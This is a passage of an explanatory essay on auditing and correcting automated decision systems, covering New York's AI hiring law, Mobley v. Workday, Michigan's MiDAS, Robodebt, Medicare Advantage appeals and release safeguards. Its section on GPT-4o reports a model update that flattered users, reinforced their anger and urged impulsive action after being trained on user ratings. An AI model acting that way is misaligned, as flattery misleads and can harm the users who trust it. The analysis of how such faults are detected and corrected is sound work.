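The city's enforcement didn't make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls.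 Better call handling will be of limited help, because a rejected applicant can't see the pattern that would justify a complaint.

The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement and a new division for data-driven investigations. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities.

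### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in California in 2023, rather than the employers that use its software. Many employers receive and screen job applications through Workday's platform, and Mobley alleges that its AI tools screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked his applications for more than 100 jobs before employers considered them. AccessJCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism* reports that some rejections arrived within minutes or hours, even overnight. That timing suggests automation, but only a comparison with other applicants could show bias.

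Workday replied that only employers make hiring decisions. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants who choose to join. The group covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations", as quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Law and the Workplace's *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage* (2025) puts the group's potential size in the millions.

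Judge Lin's reasoning supports auditing a provider as well as its customers. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin held that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40, however much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. The ruling is conditional, so once both sides have exchanged evidence, Workday can argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for a joint case.

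In March 2026, the plaintiffs amended their complaint to allege that the tools used data such as employment gaps and medical leave, which can indicate a disability (HR Dive, 2026). A paired test that changed only whether an applicant disclosed a disability would miss this, but an outcome comparison could reveal it.

On 22 June, Lin ruled that Workday must also face nationwide claims under California's anti-discrimination law because its headquarters are in the state (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). On 6 July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate.

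Private lawsuits like this one have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

### What an auditor needs

An outcome comparison requires a log of every decision, including those in which nothing happened. The log must also record which model version and instructions produced each decision. Suppose an old version selects 10% of both groups, and its replacement selects 10% of one and 6% of the other. If each runs for half the year, the annual impact ratio is 0.8, which just passes, although the current version's ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next, because the reports lacked version numbers.

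The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by people whose company sells audits, lists data reliability among the main difficulties with New York's law. Employers can ask applicants to state their race or age, but many won't answer. The kitchen shop has no record of its customers' fluency, so it would have to judge fluency from their messages. If the two groups were the same size and the shop misclassified 10% of each, a true gap of 10 percentage points would look like 8.

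To run a paired test, an auditor must be able to submit cases and see the results. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. An employer usually leases its software, so it often can't give the auditor access to the model or its training data. The city chose to regulate employers partly because it has no authority over software companies based elsewhere.

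### Auditing across many employers

Even a perfect audit of one employer can't show whether other employers reject the same people. Suppose ten firms each interview 50% of younger applicants and 45% of older ones. Every firm's audit reports an impact ratio of 0.9. If the firms decide independently, about 0.1% of younger people and 0.25% of older people who apply to all ten get no interviews. If the firms share a model that always gives the same answer for the same applicant, those figures rise to 50% and 55%. The audit reports would be identical in both cases because none tracks applicants across firms.

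A provider whose platform serves many employers may already have the records needed for this audit. It can also pool them to get a large enough sample. Forty small employers with 80 applicants from each group have 3,200 per group between them.

Pooling can create false differences, however. Suppose one employer interviews half of all applicants and another interviews a tenth, and neither considers age. If 800 younger and 200 older people apply to the first, and 200 younger and 800 older people apply to the second, the pooled interview rates are 42% for younger applicants and 18% for older ones, an impact ratio of 0.43. The auditor should therefore compare groups within each employer and type of job before combining the results. Pooling can also hide one employer's bias when the others' results are fairer. New York lets employers pool their data, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't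 tell how much of an employer's own data its published audit contained.

Privacy is a serious objection to linking applications. The linked records would show where someone had looked for work and been rejected, perhaps alongside their race or disability. The provider could replace names with codes and release only totals, but whoever holds the key to the codes could still identify people. Totals for very small groups can also identify individuals, but leaving those groups out would hide any bias against them, which is already the hardest to detect.

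Providers also object that an audit could expose trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues recommend letting auditors run any test they like through an outside connection, without seeing the model's numbers. This largely answers the objection for paired tests, which need only inputs and outputs. The auditor still has to confirm that the provider has connected the same model that customers use, for example by rerunning decisions from an employer's log.

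An audit of the provider can't replace each employer's own check, because employers choose their own instructions and cut-offs. It would be sensible for the provider to run paired tests on every new version and for each employer to compare the outcomes of its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues also propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. That would make it harder to commission an audit and then hide it.

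Even this would miss exclusion by employers that use different providers with the same bias. A regulator could look for it by submitting the same invented applications to every major provider's model and counting how many from each group were rejected by every model. This test would require no real applicants' data, but it would show only how the models treat the invented cases, not how often employers follow the models' recommendations.

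## Correcting decisions after a bias is found

Finding a bias doesn't repair the decisions an agent has already made. Their number depends on three quantities:

extra wrong decisions = decisions per day × excess error rate × days until the fault is found and fixed

The excess error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong because of the fault. Suppose a provider's refund agents make a million decisions a day across many shops. A new model version introduces a fault that makes an extra 0.5% of decisions wrong, and the provider takes 20 days to find and fix it. By then, the agents have made 100,000 extra wrong decisions.

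Cutting either the delay to two days or the excess error rate to 0.05% would leave 10,000. But a developer can usually lower the excess error rate only by anticipating the fault, whereas faster detection also limits the errors from faults nobody foresaw.

The two quantities are also linked, because small faults take longer to notice. Suppose the usual error rate is 1% and clerks review 1,000 random decisions a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise, they need about this long:

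| Excess error rate | Reviews needed | Days | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 3,500 | 3.5 | 18,000 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 80 | 80,000 |

If a company relies on random sampling alone, the smallest fault does the most damage before anyone detects it. Making a fault smaller can therefore increase the total harm.

Sorting cases into groups can make a bias much faster to detect. If the extra errors affect 0.5% of all claims, and all fall on claims in halting English, which make up 1% of the total, the agent gets about half of those claims wrong. A reviewer who thought to check them separately would find about five errors in ten claims.

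### One change for every copy

Because every copy of a model uses the same weights, a company can correct all of them at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update caused GPT-4o to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also reinforced people's doubts and anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

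The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their results with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

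The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because people often like flattery. Their ratings had probably helped cause the problem in training, so using similar ratings to check the result repeated the bias.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, which is less time than any employer would need to retrain a large human workforce.

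OpenAI then said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even small updates with their known limitations.

Withdrawing a model works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. The fault can also return if it has already entered the next model's training data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. Withdrawal changes only future answers, so it doesn't help someone who has already followed the model's bad advice. If a refund agent had the fault, its wrong refusals would remain in force.

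### Michigan's fraud findings

Two government systems from the 2010s show how long it can take to correct earlier decisions. Both used fixed rules rather than a language model, but past decisions stay in place when a rule is switched off, just as they do when a model is replaced.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud by benefit claimants. The agency adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when it owed the federal government $3.8 billion (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). When people later challenged the fraud findings, their lawyers discovered that the state could offer no supporting evidence.

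The agency stopped issuing automated findings in August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). It took two more years to finish reviewing the cases from October 2013 onwards. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed:

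| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap between the first two rows doesn't measure how much they helped. Even so, the agency reversed nearly half of the findings that had involved a person.

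Carr and others give an error rate of 93%, which matches an earlier batch of 22,427 cases covered in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so some people still owed money after a reversal.

The cases involved 49,910 people, and the agency refunded more than $20.8 million. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. If the agency had waited for people to appeal, about 44,000 mistaken findings would have stood.

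Refunds did not undo all the harm the findings caused. Carr describes people who lost their homes or cars, went bankrupt, and were still failing credit checks years later. About 3,000 people shared a $20 million settlement for such losses. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), a court approved it on 29 January 2024. That was more than eight years after the automated findings stopped.

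### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, their income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. Anyone who couldn't explain the difference was given a debt to repay.

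Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Federal Court of Australia judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their tax refunds, bank accounts and later benefits.

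Most of the delay came after the problem had been detected. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. In Beach's view, this was clear by 2017 at the latest, yet the scheme continued for another two and a half years. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes a public inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunals' decisions. The department could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, but that would have made the cases public.

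The government has since refunded or cancelled the debts. It also paid about A$112 million under a first settlement, and in June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$475 million in additional compensation. The second settlement covers some relatives of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or have their losses assessed individually. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the individual payments to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

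Administering these payments may cost up to A$60 million. According to SBS, about 125,000 people registered for the settlement, so administration may cost up to about A$480 per person. The scheme itself lost money. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that it saved A$406 million, against a target of A$4.7 billion, and cost A$971 million.

Reopening an AI agent's decisions could be harder than reopening Robodebt's, because the records don't show which decisions a model's bias affected. Robodebt's fault was a written rule, so officials could identify the debts that depended on averaging.

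### What appeals reveal

Appeals can reveal a fault without an audit, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. In Medicare Advantage, for example, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, insurers often require approval before a patient receives treatment. The appeal figures show who appeals and what happens next, but they don't measure the accuracy of software, because clinical staff take part in these decisions.

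Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, at least in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

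About 80% of appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all refusals, because nobody contested 88.5% of them. Successful appeals account for only about 9% of refusals. If all the uncontested refusals were correct, about 9% of refusals were wrong. If none were correct, about 98% were wrong. Even the 9% isn't a firm minimum because, as KFF notes, an insurer may reverse a refusal after receiving a document that was missing from the original request.

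Reviewing a random sample of decisions gives a far better estimate of how many were wrong. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts and doctors reviewed 247 refusals that 15 large insurers issued during one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13.3% of refused requests met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these wrong refusals within three months.

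The two sets of figures come from different years and use different standards, so they can't be compared exactly. Still, the large gap between 13% and 80% suggests that people appeal mainly when they have a strong case or can supply better evidence.

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals of skilled nursing care in June 2024, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Its investigators concluded that insurers had initially denied some people necessary care. Patients had appealed only 18% of all refusals of such care, so the investigators were also concerned about the refusals that went unappealed.

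The investigators also found that insurers refused 40% of requests from people living in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else, a difference that a reversal rate alone would not have shown. There may be good medical reasons for the difference, and the investigators recommended that the regulator look into it.

Appeals can even mislead the shop about which group is worse affected. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1,000 customers who write fluent English and 1,000 who don't. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second complain, the shop receives 200 complaints from fluent writers and 50 from the others, and may conclude that fluent writers have the bigger problem. A low reversal rate would not be reassuring either if another copy of the same model decided the appeals.

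The shop can still use appeals as an alarm. When it reverses a refusal, it should check a random sample of similar cases in which nobody complained.

### Making decisions easier to correct

A company can reopen decisions only if it can find them. If the refund provider's logs record which model version made each decision, the provider can narrow its search to the 20 million decisions from the 20 faulty days. Clerks would still need about 830,000 hours to review them at two and a half minutes each. But if the logs also contain the original claims, the provider can run them through the corrected model for $200,000, at one cent per claim. If the two versions disagree on 300,000 claims, clerks can review those in 12,500 hours. They should also check a random sample of the remaining claims, because the new version may share some of the old one's errors.

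The logs should also record where each decision was sent. Otherwise, a shop might delete a false fraud flag while a payment company keeps its copy. The main drawback of such detailed logs is the risk to privacy, since they contain customers' addresses and photographs. A company that deletes them after a month protects its customers better, but it can't reopen older decisions.

*Delaying an action* leaves time to cancel it. If the provider held every refusal and payment for one day, it could stop only the last day's errors, which in the first example are 5,000 of the 100,000. If it found the fault in two days, the same hold would stop half of the 10,000 errors. A delay is therefore most useful when the provider finds faults quickly. It also makes every customer wait, including the great majority whose decisions were correct.

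Some actions can take effect at once and still be reversed later. The shop could suspend a suspicious account instead of deleting it, or issue store credit while a payment is pending. But someone has to bear the risk of a reversal. If the customer has already spent the credit, they may have to pay it back, or the shop must absorb the loss.

*Limits* stop an agent after a certain amount of activity until someone has checked its work. If each of 400 copies has a limit of $5,000 in refunds a day, together they could still pay out $2 million a day. Because the copies share their faults, the company also needs a limit on their combined total. Any limit will sometimes block legitimate work. If a manufacturer recalls a dangerous blender, thousands of valid claims may arrive on the same day.

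In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version a small share of the work before extending it to the rest. Suppose the provider assigns the new version a random 1% of decisions, and clerks review 1,000 decisions a day from each version. They need about eight days for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 1.5%. If the new version is the worse one, it makes about 400 extra errors in that time, instead of the 40,000 it would make if it handled every decision.

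The small share also makes rare faults harder to find. The new version makes 80,000 decisions in eight days, so a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 may not occur at all. A trial is also of little use if it measures the wrong thing, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

Waiting also allows avoidable errors when the new version is better. If the new version lowers the error rate from 1.5% to 1%, limiting it to 1% of the work for eight days leaves about 39,600 errors that an immediate full release would have prevented. A fix for a serious known fault may therefore justify a faster release than an ordinary update.
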